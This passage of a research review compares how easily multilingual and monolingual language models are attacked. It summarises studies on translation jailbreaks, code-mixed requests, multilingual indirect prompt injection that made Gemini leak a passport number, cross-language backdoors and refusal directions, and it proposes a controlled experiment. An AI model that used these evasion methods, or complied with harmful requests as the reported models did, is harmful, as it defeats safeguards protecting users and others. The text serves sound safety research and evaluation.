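| Russian, from the Skolkovo Institute | 0.81 | under 0.01 | 0.47 (English) |
| Russian, based on RuBERT | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.36 (English), 0.29 (German), 0.23 (French), 0.11 (Spanish) |

Foreign words lowered the multilingual filter's score about as much as English words did, so these figures don't support Berezin and colleagues' claim that the ability to handle many languages is the main weakness of multilingual models. The attack also fooled both Russian filters, although Russian words worked better on them. Berezin and colleagues say some monolingual models fail this way because they were exposed to another language in pretraining. A filter without that exposure might be harder to fool, but they did not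 compare filters with and without it.

When both the message and the added words were in English, the XLM-R filter was slightly more robust than filters based on BERT and RoBERTa (another English model), whose scores fell to 0.30 and 0.13. All of this evidence is weak, because each filter was tested on only one or two abusive phrases and the scores varied erratically. For example, the Skolkovo filter's score was 0.29 after two English words were added and 0.75 after three.

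### Forbidden requests in translation

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past the refusal. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) ran the best-known test of translation as a jailbreak in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They translated 520 unsafe English requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. Human annotators sorted the answers into three groups. The table gives the results for seven of the languages and for the English originals.

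| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Other papers usually quote a success rate of 79%. This is higher than any figure in the table because an attack counted as successful if GPT-4 complied in at least one of the four lower-resourced languages, so the attacker had four tries, compared with one in English. But the rate for Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi combined, counted the same way, was only 11%, so the extra tries explain little of the gap with English.

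The ranking of languages is hard to interpret because of the "unclear" answers, which include nonsense, misreadings of the request and replies that merely translated it. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests and complied in 86% of its clear answers in Hmong. The attack's lower success rate in Hmong therefore suggests poor understanding or poor translation, and is not evidence that the safety training worked better in Hmong than in Zulu.

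This comparison between languages includes no English-only chat model. Such a model would probably not understand the Zulu requests, so the attack would not work on it. By the weakest-language measure, GPT-4's knowledge of Zulu was a clear disadvantage. In English, GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests, which leaves almost no room for a monolingual model to do better. The version tested dates from June 2023, and Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness before publishing, so the figures describe an older model.

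*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a lower rate for GPT-4, using a different set of requests and languages. GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer in at least one language 27.3% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 44.8% of the time. With high-resource languages alone, GPT-4's rate was 5.7%. Adding an explicitly malicious instruction to the requests raised that rate to 60.0%, and raised the rate across all the languages to 79.1%. The instruction therefore increased GPT-4's rate more than the wider choice of languages did.

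Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, investigated which stage of training produces the gap. Models gave more unsafe and more irrelevant answers to malicious prompts in lower-resourced languages. The researchers then gave models further safety training, using a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Training in high-resourced languages made the models safer, but training in lower-resourced languages barely helped. They conclude that the bottleneck lies in pretraining. If so, English-centred safety training can't be the whole cause. However, the dataset was originally in English, so poor translations could have produced a similar result.

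One experiment comes closer to testing whether an extra language weakens a model. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that Upadhayay and Behzadan taught a safety-trained model a lower-resourced language using only harmless text, and that the model then became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Few other studies compare the same model before and after it learned a language. But any further training might weaken refusals, so to isolate the effect of the language, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless English text.

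### Newer models that are weakest in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the largest of these tests. They sent 315 unsafe requests in ten languages to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT models were often easiest to attack in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would predict. Grok showed the opposite pattern, and attacks on it succeeded at an average rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

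Twenty-two of the 61 configurations did worst in English: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. These results aren't all independent, because the 61 configurations come from 16 models run at different sampling settings. The models named in the results include many small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they don't represent each company's strongest system.

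Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali just because it did not understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers. After they corrected for those, its rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any lower-resourced language.

They also fitted a statistical model to separate a weakness of one chat model from the effects of a language or a badly translated request. The probability that model *j* gives a safe answer to request *i* in language *l* is:

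*P*(safe) = *σ*(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼₗ) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*ₗ + *τ*ᵢₗ)]), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

- *θ*ⱼ is the model's general safety, and *δ*ⱼₗ adjusts it for the language.
- *β*ᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- *γ*ₗ is the difficulty that the language adds for every model.
- *τ*ᵢₗ is any further difficulty of that request in that language.
- *α*ᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

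Suppose *α* is 1, the model's terms add up to 1 and the request's difficulty is −2. The probability of a safe answer is then *σ*(3), or 95%. If the language adds 1 to the difficulty, the probability drops to *σ*(2), or 88%. For Grok versions without step-by-step reasoning, *δ* was mostly positive outside English, meaning they were safer in those languages than expected from their English results. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values.

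On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Compared with the first set, this group gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok configurations. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not limited to Grok or to one test. It also means that a model's weakest language can depend on which requests and languages the tester chooses.

In lower-resourced languages, however, the same request more often received a safe answer on one try and an unsafe one on another, which helps an attacker who can try again. If each try has a 10% chance of success, ten independent tries have a 65% chance of at least one success.

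Two other reports find that safeguards are weaker outside English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by government testers from several countries, safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. These results rely on human judgements. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares prompts in ten African languages with their English translations, and reports that models refused unsafe requests more often in English. Some of that gap came from the standard refusal detector, which found fewer refusals in the African languages than the researchers' own detector did, perhaps because theirs could read longer texts without cutting them off.

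### When translation spoils the attack

Translation can also make an attack less effective. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as an email. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find English instructions that made an undefended Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number. They then translated the instructions into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Success rates fell for 74% of them, especially for those that worked best in English. Some of the weaker instructions worked better in translation, most of all in Chinese.

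This test favoured English because the search had tuned the wording in English and nobody tuned the translations. Chance may also have contributed, since an instruction that does unusually well in one round of testing tends to do worse in the next, and a poor one tends to improve, even if the language makes no difference. Shi and colleagues present the result as a baseline and say they did not study other languages systematically. They included no lower-resourced language.

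Shi and colleagues discuss a defence that inserts a special marker at regular intervals into text from untrusted sources. It seems to work mainly by breaking up the words of any hidden instruction, so they expect it to protect less well against instructions in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a whole word.

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) translated the text of attacks on nine open-weight models that accept both images and text. It used Turkish and Farsi as lower-resourced languages, although both have far more digital text than Zulu. The last column shows attacks whose sentences alternated between lower-resourced languages.

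| Model | Original | Italian | Chinese | Turkish | Farsi | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 53.5% | 60.4% | 51.1% | 69.1% | 58.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.4% | 52.1% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.0% | 46.9% | 29.5% | 45.7% | 42.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 45.7% | 51.5% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 53.3% | 50.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 80.2% | 79.6% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
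| GLM-4.6V Flash | 84.4% | 72.9% | 84.4% | 62.0% | 72.9% | 36.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 67.7% | 40.6% | 47.5% | 21.6% | 29.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 60.4% | 36.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 57.2% | 21.0% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 13.9% | 8.7% |

In Turkish and Farsi, Gemma, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 became easier to attack, Ministral and Qwen3.6 barely changed, and the other four models became harder to attack. Gallivanone and colleagues suggest that translation helps the attacker only as long as the model still understands the request. Their attacks often rely on elaborate role-play, which a model with weak Turkish may fail to follow. The figures fit this explanation, since the four models that became harder to attack in Turkish and Farsi also became harder to attack in Italian, a high-resource language. The researchers acknowledge that a tendency to refuse unfamiliar input could also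 make a model harder to attack.

LLaVA is probably the closest of the nine to an English-only model, because its text component derives from the English-centred Llama 2. The original attack worked more often on LLaVA than on Gemma or any of the Qwen models, but translating it into Farsi cut its success rate on LLaVA by three-quarters. If the cause is poor comprehension of Farsi, this resistance is of little use to Farsi speakers, who would also get poor answers to ordinary questions.

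Mixing languages lowered the success rate for every model except Gemma. But Dan and colleagues cite work by Yoo and colleagues in which code-mixed requests were more effective at eliciting unsafe answers than single-language requests. Both results could hold if the mixed-language requests in *PHANTOM* were too hard for most of the models to understand. An automated judge scored the *PHANTOM* answers without manual checks, so small differences between languages deserve little weight.

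### Is the model at fault, or the filter?

AI companies have begun to set out how to test for these failures, though mostly without publishing new results. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. Tests for those dangers are still mostly in English. Multilingual safety tests in general tend to cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

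The brief lists translated requests, mixed languages, unusual scripts and prompt injections in other languages among the known ways to get past safeguards. It also warns that a model may misjudge what is harmful in a particular culture, and that a test translated from English can miss such errors. It cites Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can degrade outside English, but does not mention that Zhang and colleagues found over a third of their configurations to be weakest in English.

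It is unclear from the Frontier Model Forum's brief whether failures in other languages come from the model, from the separate filters that chat services usually use to screen requests and answers, or from both. This matters more for the comparison with monolingual models, because a request in another language may get past a filter that works only in English. The service's failure would then look like evidence against multilingual models, although the part that failed was monolingual. The brief therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. It also advises developers to report results for each language instead of a single overall score, and to check automated judges in every language before relying on them. In the joint government exercise, automated and human judgements differed most in Japanese and Telugu.

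## What a fair comparison has to hold constant

None of the experiments described so far compares a monolingual model with a multilingual one that differs from it only in its languages. Most don't attack a monolingual model, and the others compare models that also differ in size, training text and vocabulary. Researchers who study multilingual training for other reasons have already worked out most of the design for a better experiment.

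### The designs side by side

The table shows what each study matched between its monolingual and multilingual victim models. "Broadly" means the models share a general design but differ in detail. A dash means the study had no such pair to match.

| Study | Comparison | Monolingual victim | Size | Training data | Vocabulary | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Same-language | BERT | No | No | No | Yes |
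| Lent | Same-language, between-language | Goldfish | No | No | No | No |
| Berezin and colleagues | Same-language | English and Russian filters | No | No | No | Broadly |
| Chen, Lent and Bjerva | Same-language (English) | GTR | No | No | No | No |
| *Against All Odds* | Same-language (Hebrew, Chinese) | AlephBERT, text2vec | No | No | No | Broadly |
| *ALGEN* | Same-language | GTR | No | No | No | Broadly for mT5 only |
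| Nazare and colleagues | Same-language, between-language | None (English-centred) | Roughly | No | No | Broadly |
| Mishra and colleagues | Monolingual models in four languages | Yes, but no multilingual one | – | – | – | – |
| He, Beniwal, Wang and their colleagues (backdoors) | Between-language | None | – | – | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Between-language | None | – | – | – | – |
| Tan and Joty | Mixed-language input | None | – | – | – | – |
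| Yong, Zhang, Gallivanone and their colleagues (translated requests) | Between-language | None | – | – | – | – |

Six studies attacked both a monolingual and a multilingual model, and none matched total size, training data or vocabulary. No study included a monolingual model in a weakest-language comparison. Upadhayay and Behzadan's before-and-after test avoids some of these problems because a model's architecture stays the same when it learns a language.

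Whether two models are the same size depends on what the researcher counts. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues approximate the number of parameters in an encoder as:

*N* ≈ 4*LH*² + 2*LHF* + *VH*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of values that represent each token, *F* the width of a layer at its widest point and *V* the number of word pieces in the vocabulary. BERT and XLM-R base both have *L* = 12, *H* = 768 and *F* = 3,072, so the first two terms come to 85 million for each. The vocabulary adds about 23 million parameters for BERT and 192 million for XLM-R base. This makes XLM-R base about two and a half times the size of BERT, but all its extra parameters are in its vocabulary. The same is true of mBERT's extra parameters.

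Most of the size gap between the 1 GB Goldfish and XLM-R base, which had almost equal clean accuracy in Lent's study, also comes from their vocabularies. The Goldfish model has 125 million parameters and XLM-R base has 279 million. Both have roughly 85 million without their vocabularies, assuming that Goldfish also uses 768 values per token. A study that claims to match model size should report whether the parameter count includes the vocabulary.

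### English models that have read other languages

An English-only model is an imperfect control because its training text can contain other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over five collections of English training text and a sample of a sixth. All six contained text in other languages, estimated at between 300,000 and 406 million tokens per collection. The share was 0.78% in RoBERTa's training text and 0.22% in T5's, although T5's developers had used a classifier to remove non-English text.

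The figures are estimates because language classifiers make mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection and found that most were entirely in another language. But 55 of the 200 lines from a collection of stories were in English.

Even these small amounts seem to help models handle other languages. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to label parts of speech in other languages, it scored only 2.65 points below XLM-R base on average. It also did better in languages that made up more of its training text. The researchers conclude that no model pretrained at scale is truly monolingual.

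How much this matters for security depends on how much foreign text it takes to make a model more or less vulnerable. If the effect grows steadily with the amount, a fraction of a percent in the English model's training text will hardly affect the comparison, because multilingual models are trained on far more. English makes up only about an eighth of XLM-R's training collection by size, and 40% of the training text for the models in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on up to 400 languages. But if a little foreign text is enough to produce the whole effect, models such as RoBERTa already have the weakness, and comparing them with multilingual models would miss it. Of the English victim models, BERT has the cleanest training text, with no other language making up more than 0.01% of it.

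### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and they must measure them accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, but comparisons of monolingual and multilingual models can fail in the same ways.

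Testers often attack each model only on the items it answered correctly, which makes the comparison unfair because each model gets a different test. Suppose a test has 100 easy sentences and 100 hard ones, and the attack flips 20% of either model's correct answers on easy sentences and 60% on hard ones. The stronger model gets all the easy sentences and 80 of the hard ones right, so the attack flips 68 of its 180 correct answers, or 38%. The weaker model gets all the easy sentences but only 20 of the hard ones right, so the attack flips 32 of 120, or 27%. The weaker model looks safer, although both are equally vulnerable on sentences of the same difficulty. If the weaker model's 20 hard sentences are among the stronger model's 80, the tester can count only the 120 sentences that both models got right. Both rates are then 27%.

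The bias can also go in the opposite direction if many of the weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses, as some of the smallest Goldfish model's probably were. Counting only the items both models answered correctly before the attack would give them the same test but discard many of the hard items, so a study should also report each model's accuracy under attack on the whole test.

The number of attempts also matters. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Two models with the same success rate on a single attempt can also differ greatly over repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt at any request has a 10% chance of getting past one model, while another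 model always complies with the same 10% of requests and never with the rest. With ten attempts per request, an attacker would succeed on about 65% of requests against the first model but only 10% against the second.

Comparisons between languages can also mislead if an automated judge decides which attacks succeeded and is less accurate in some languages than others. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed in both English and Swahili, but the judge recognises 95% of the successes in English and only 60% in Swahili. If it also wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes in both languages, the measured rates would be 30% in English and 19% in Swahili, so Swahili would look much safer.

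### Translated tests and attacks designed for English

Many of the results comparing languages rely on translated text, such as the forbidden requests sent to GPT-4 and the prompts used to extract personal data. Lent cites evidence that translated text is simpler than text originally written in a language, and that models often score higher on it. A classifier tested on text translated into Hindi may therefore seem more reliable than it would be on text originally written in Hindi. Lent warns that relying on machine translation could lead researchers to underestimate the threat to lower-resourced languages.

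Poor translation can distort the results in either direction. A chatbot may give a harmless answer to a garbled request because it did not understand the request, while a classifier may mislabel a garbled sentence before anyone attacks it. This is less of a problem in a same-language comparison, where both models receive the same sentences. In a between-language comparison, the English text is usually original and the rest translated, so a difference in results could come from the translation or the language. Testers could use original text in every language, but the items would then differ in meaning. Testing with both original and translated text would show whether the ranking of languages depends on the translation.

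Attack methods can also suit English better than other languages. Some attacks imitate typing errors by deleting or replacing letters, which often looks natural in English. Lent points out that the same edits can change the meaning of a Chinese text, where a more natural mistake would involve the wrong tone. In Arabic, typical errors involve the marks added to letters, and deleting the first or last letter of a word can produce an impossible combination. If an attacker used the English method unchanged, it might fail because it was unsuitable, and the low success rate would make Chinese or Arabic look safe.

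A weak attack can also hide a vulnerability within one language. A tester who used only Lent's round-trip translation through Zulu would think XLM-R base much safer than it looks under TextFooler. But stronger attacks often need language tools, and Lent found readily available part-of-speech taggers for only 45 of the 70 languages.

### What the XLM-R paper matched

Conneau and colleagues wanted to know whether multilingual models perform worse than monolingual ones on ordinary tasks, so they trained both kinds from scratch, which none of the security studies in the table did. For each of seven languages (English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu), they trained one monolingual BERT on Wikipedia and another on web text. They also trained two multilingual models, both called XLM-7, on all seven languages, one using Wikipedia and the other web text.

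All 16 models have BERT's base architecture. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the monolingual models vocabularies of 40,000 word pieces and the multilingual ones 150,000. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on web text.

| Model | Examples used for fine-tuning | English | Average of seven languages |
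|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual BERTs | One language per model | 86.7% | 77.5% |
| XLM-7 | English only | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| XLM-7 | All seven languages | 87.2% | 80.0% |

The multilingual model was slightly worse than the monolingual ones when it was fine-tuned on English examples alone, and better when it was fine-tuned on translated examples as well. Security tests should therefore also hold the fine-tuning data constant, because changing it can reverse a ranking even when the pretrained models stay the same.

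The study matched the number and width of the layers, the source of the text and the task. It did not match total size, which by the formula above is about 116 million parameters for a monolingual model and 200 million for XLM-7. It also did not match the vocabulary available to each language, since dividing XLM-7's 150,000 word pieces evenly among seven languages would give each about 21,000. Conneau and colleagues do not report how many steps they trained these models for, so it is unclear whether XLM-7 was trained on English as much as the English BERT was.

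The fine-tuning data also matched only in English. A French-only model could not have learned the task from English examples, so it presumably learned from French translations. XLM-7 saw only English examples and then had to answer questions in French. In English, where both models could learn from the same examples, the monolingual model led by 1.0 point with web text and 2.2 points with Wikipedia.

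Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) matched their models more closely in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*. They trained 1,989 monolingual models for 252 languages and 8,454 multilingual ones. Each multilingual model had a target language, with the same amount of text and the same tokenizer as a monolingual model for that language. The researchers added between 10 million and one billion tokens from ten other languages, using a separate vocabulary for them.

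This is a good template for a security experiment, but the models had at most 45 million parameters. At that size, adding languages made the models much worse at predicting text in high-resource languages. For a language with one billion tokens of its own, adding one billion tokens from similar languages hurt predictions about as much as removing 63% of that language's text. If an attack worked better on such a model, the cause could be that the model was worse at English.

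### A decisive experiment

Larger models may avoid that problem. Foroutan and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always using 40 billion tokens of English and dividing the rest among 25 to 400 languages. When the languages kept their natural shares of the data, the models' loss (average prediction error) on English text was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. A security test needs models like these, which are equally good at English before the attack.

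However, models with similar loss can still differ in accuracy. When the researchers gave smaller languages a larger share, the loss with 25 languages was almost the same, at 2.675, but average accuracy on English benchmarks was 43% instead of 50%. A security experiment should therefore check clean accuracy on the task it attacks, as well as loss.

Researchers who add languages must also choose whether to keep the total amount of text the same, so that other languages replace some of the English, or keep the amount of English the same, so that the model trains for longer. The table shows both options, starting from an English-only model trained on 100 billion tokens. The last column is based on Foroutan and colleagues' report that training a three-billion-parameter model took 256 graphics processors (GPUs) about 18 hours per 100 billion tokens.

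| Share of other languages | Fixed total: English tokens | Fixed English: tokens added | Fixed English: total tokens | Fixed English: GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 billion | 0 | 100 billion | 4,608 |
| 20% | 80 billion | 25 billion | 125 billion | 5,760 |
| 40% | 60 billion | 67 billion | 167 billion | 7,680 |
| 60% | 40 billion | 150 billion | 250 billion | 11,520 |

If the total amount of training text is fixed, the model in the last row trains on only 40% as much English as the English-only model. If it is easier to attack, having less English could be the reason. If the amount of English is fixed instead, the model trains two and a half times as long as the English-only model, and the longer training could be the reason.

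Training one more model, on 250 billion tokens of English alone, would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could then compare the mixed model, trained on 100 billion English tokens and 150 billion in other languages, with two English-only models, one trained on the same amount of English and the other trained for just as long. If attacks succeeded more often against the mixed model than against both of these, neither missing English nor longer training would easily explain the result. If the attack success rate for the mixed model fell between the rates for the English-only models, the other languages might have had no effect.

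Comparing models trained on 20%, 40% and 60% foreign text would show whether vulnerability rises with the amount of foreign text. Researchers could also divide the same 150 billion tokens among one, six, 25 and 100 languages to test whether the number of languages matters. They could also attack the mixed models in those languages to compare how vulnerable each model is in its weakest language.

All the models would have the same layers and vocabulary. The vocabulary would include the word pieces of a good English-only model, so that English text splits the same way in every model, and the English-only models would leave most of the non-English pieces unused. The English training text would still contain some text in other languages, but researchers could measure how much. At T5's rate of 0.22%, 100 billion tokens would include 220 million non-English ones, less than a hundredth of the 25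 billion added in the first step.

Each attack would then need equal effort against every model:

- **Altered inputs:** The attacker gets the same number of queries per sentence, and the main score covers only sentences that every model labelled correctly. All the models also receive one fixed set of altered sentences.
- **Backdoors:** Every model gets the same poisoned English examples in the same fine-tuning data, at doses low enough for the backdoor to fail sometimes.
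- **Embedding inversion:** The attacker trains a new attack model for each victim, with the same texts and computing time, then repeats the test with an attack model of an unrelated design.
- **Training-data extraction:** Before pretraining, the researchers hide invented names and random phone numbers in the shared English text. A model that completes one correctly is then very unlikely to have guessed it.

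Attacks that use the same number of queries may still require different amounts of computation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that extra models and longer responses add computation, so the study should report computing time too. It would also need about 1,500 test sentences per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 45%, if the two sets of results were independent. Lent's classifiers had an average of 134. Attacking every model on the same sentences would probably reduce the number needed.

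Training the four models in the table's fixed-English columns and the longer-trained English model would take about 41,000 GPU hours. Training each one three times to measure chance variation would take about 123,000 hours and cost about $370,000, assuming $3 per GPU hour. With models of 1.1 billion parameters, which Foroutan and colleagues trained in about 1,320 GPU hours per 100 billion tokens, the cost would fall to about $106,000. Neither dollar figure includes the cost of running the attacks.

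This experiment would answer the question only for English. The web collection behind XLM-R has 55.6 billion tokens of English but only 275 million of Swahili, so a Swahili-only model could not train on anywhere near 100 billion tokens of different text. Researchers would have to use much smaller models, like those of Chang and colleagues. Adding moderate amounts of text from other languages improved those models' performance in lower-resource languages, so matching both the training text and clean accuracy may be impossible for Swahili. A more practical test would compare the best Swahili-only model a developer could build with the best multilingual model available at the same cost.

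## Proposed explanations for a difference and the evidence for each

If a well-matched experiment showed that multilingual models are easier to attack, it would not by itself show why. There are five plausible explanations, and they apply to different comparisons. For example, a shortage of parameters could make a multilingual model easier to attack in English than an English-only model. Safety training written only in English could make the same model easier to attack in Swahili than in English, but it couldn't explain a difference between the two models in English.

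| Explanation | Can it explain a gap between a multilingual and a monolingual model in the same language? | Can it explain a gap between the languages of one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Yes | Partly, if some languages get less of the capacity |
| Shared representations | Only if the attack enters through another language | Yes |
| Tokenisation | Yes, though probably less in English | Yes |
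| Defences built for English | Not in English; elsewhere only if the monolingual model has defences of its own | Yes |
| Model size and training data | Yes, in either direction | Data can, size alone can't |

### Limited capacity

An English-only model can use all its parameters for English, while a multilingual model of the same size must also use them for other languages. The multilingual model may therefore learn cruder distinctions in each language, so that a small change to the input can alter its answer.

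Conneau and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy from adding languages to a model, which they called the curse of multilinguality. They trained models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in lower-resourced languages, because the models could apply what they learned in one language to another. Beyond 15, accuracy fell across all languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with seven languages and 67.7% with 100. Making the model wider offset the loss with 30 languages but not with 100, which the researchers attribute to not having enlarged the vocabulary.

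Each added language may also have left less training time for the others, so this experiment can't distinguish the effect of too few parameters from that of too little training. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) does separate the two, though for an unusual kind of model that reads text as images. The researchers kept the data and computation for each language fixed, and scores in the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks as more languages were added. A larger model more than made up for the loss, but it would probably have done better with four languages too, so extra capacity can offset the harm from adding languages without removing it.

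How large is the cost in ordinary text models? Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They describe a model's loss in one language as:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* · *K*^*φ* / *N*^*α* + *B* · *K*^*ψ* / *D*^*β*

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in that language. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The fitted value of *φ* is 0.11, so more languages require more parameters. The fitted value of *ψ* is −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the text needed per language, because the model learns part of each language from the others. To cover four times as many languages at the same loss, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Longpre and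 colleagues call this a mild curse. The loss of efficiency was greatest for English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

Other studies find no clear loss of performance from adding languages. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) compares models trained on one, two, three and four languages, with 515 billion tokens each, and reports no significant drop in English, French or German performance. Foroutan and colleagues found that English performance held steady as they increased the number of training languages from 25 to 400. They did not include an English-only model in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether the first 25 languages reduced English performance.

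All of these studies measure accuracy or prediction, and a less accurate model isn't always easier to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked classifiers of many sizes and counted only the examples that each model had classified correctly before the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which was also more accurate. On spam, the smallest and largest models both had an accuracy of at least 98%, yet the attack worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. A difference of a few points in accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict which model is easier to attack. In the Goldfish and XLM-R results, too, two models with nearly equal accuracy differed in how well they withstood the attack.

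If limited capacity is the cause, a multilingual model should be weaker against altered inputs than an English-only model of the same size, but leak less of its English training text. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, and a multilingual model has less room for English. Researchers could check this by training both kinds of model at several widths, with the same text and vocabulary. A gap in robustness caused by limited capacity should narrow as the models get wider, whereas one caused by tokenisation or missing safety data should mostly remain.

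### Shared representations

Multilingual models often represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, so training in one language can change their behaviour in another. An attacker can therefore use training data in another language to reach English users, which wouldn't work with an English-only model. However, Beniwal and colleagues found that backdoors spread between languages far more in Gemma than in Aya.

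Fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one language can also make it unsafe in others. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment by Poppi and colleagues in which a small toxic dataset had this effect.

Defences can spread by the same route. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traces the pathways inside a model that support its safety behaviour. The model was safer in languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages. It also lost more safety in those languages when researchers blocked the shared pathways, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

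Research on refusals has found something similar. A chat model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to a single direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the directions for different languages are nearly parallel, provided the model refuses reliably in those languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

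The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and how clearly its activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A separation score of 0 means the two groups overlap, and 1 means they are completely distinct. The last column shows results after Ivanova strengthened the refusal signal taken from English.

| Language | Complied | Separation | Complied with stronger English signal |
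|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

The English signal almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Disrupting the signal also had a strong effect in Belarusian, so an attack can use the same connection as a defence. Ivanova found that signals taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language.

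The compliance figures probably exaggerate the danger, because they include every answer that isn't a refusal. A confused reply in Tajik would count as compliance even if it gave no help. In Belarusian, 24% of the answers counted as compliance but only 16% as successful attacks. The results also cover only one model and rely on an automated judge.

It is unclear whether developers can rely on this connection and train for safety in English alone. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that English-only safety training improved safety in other languages, in models that accept both images and text. But the researchers updated only neurons chosen because several languages shared them. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) notes that common defences work in English but often have no such mechanism for reaching other languages.

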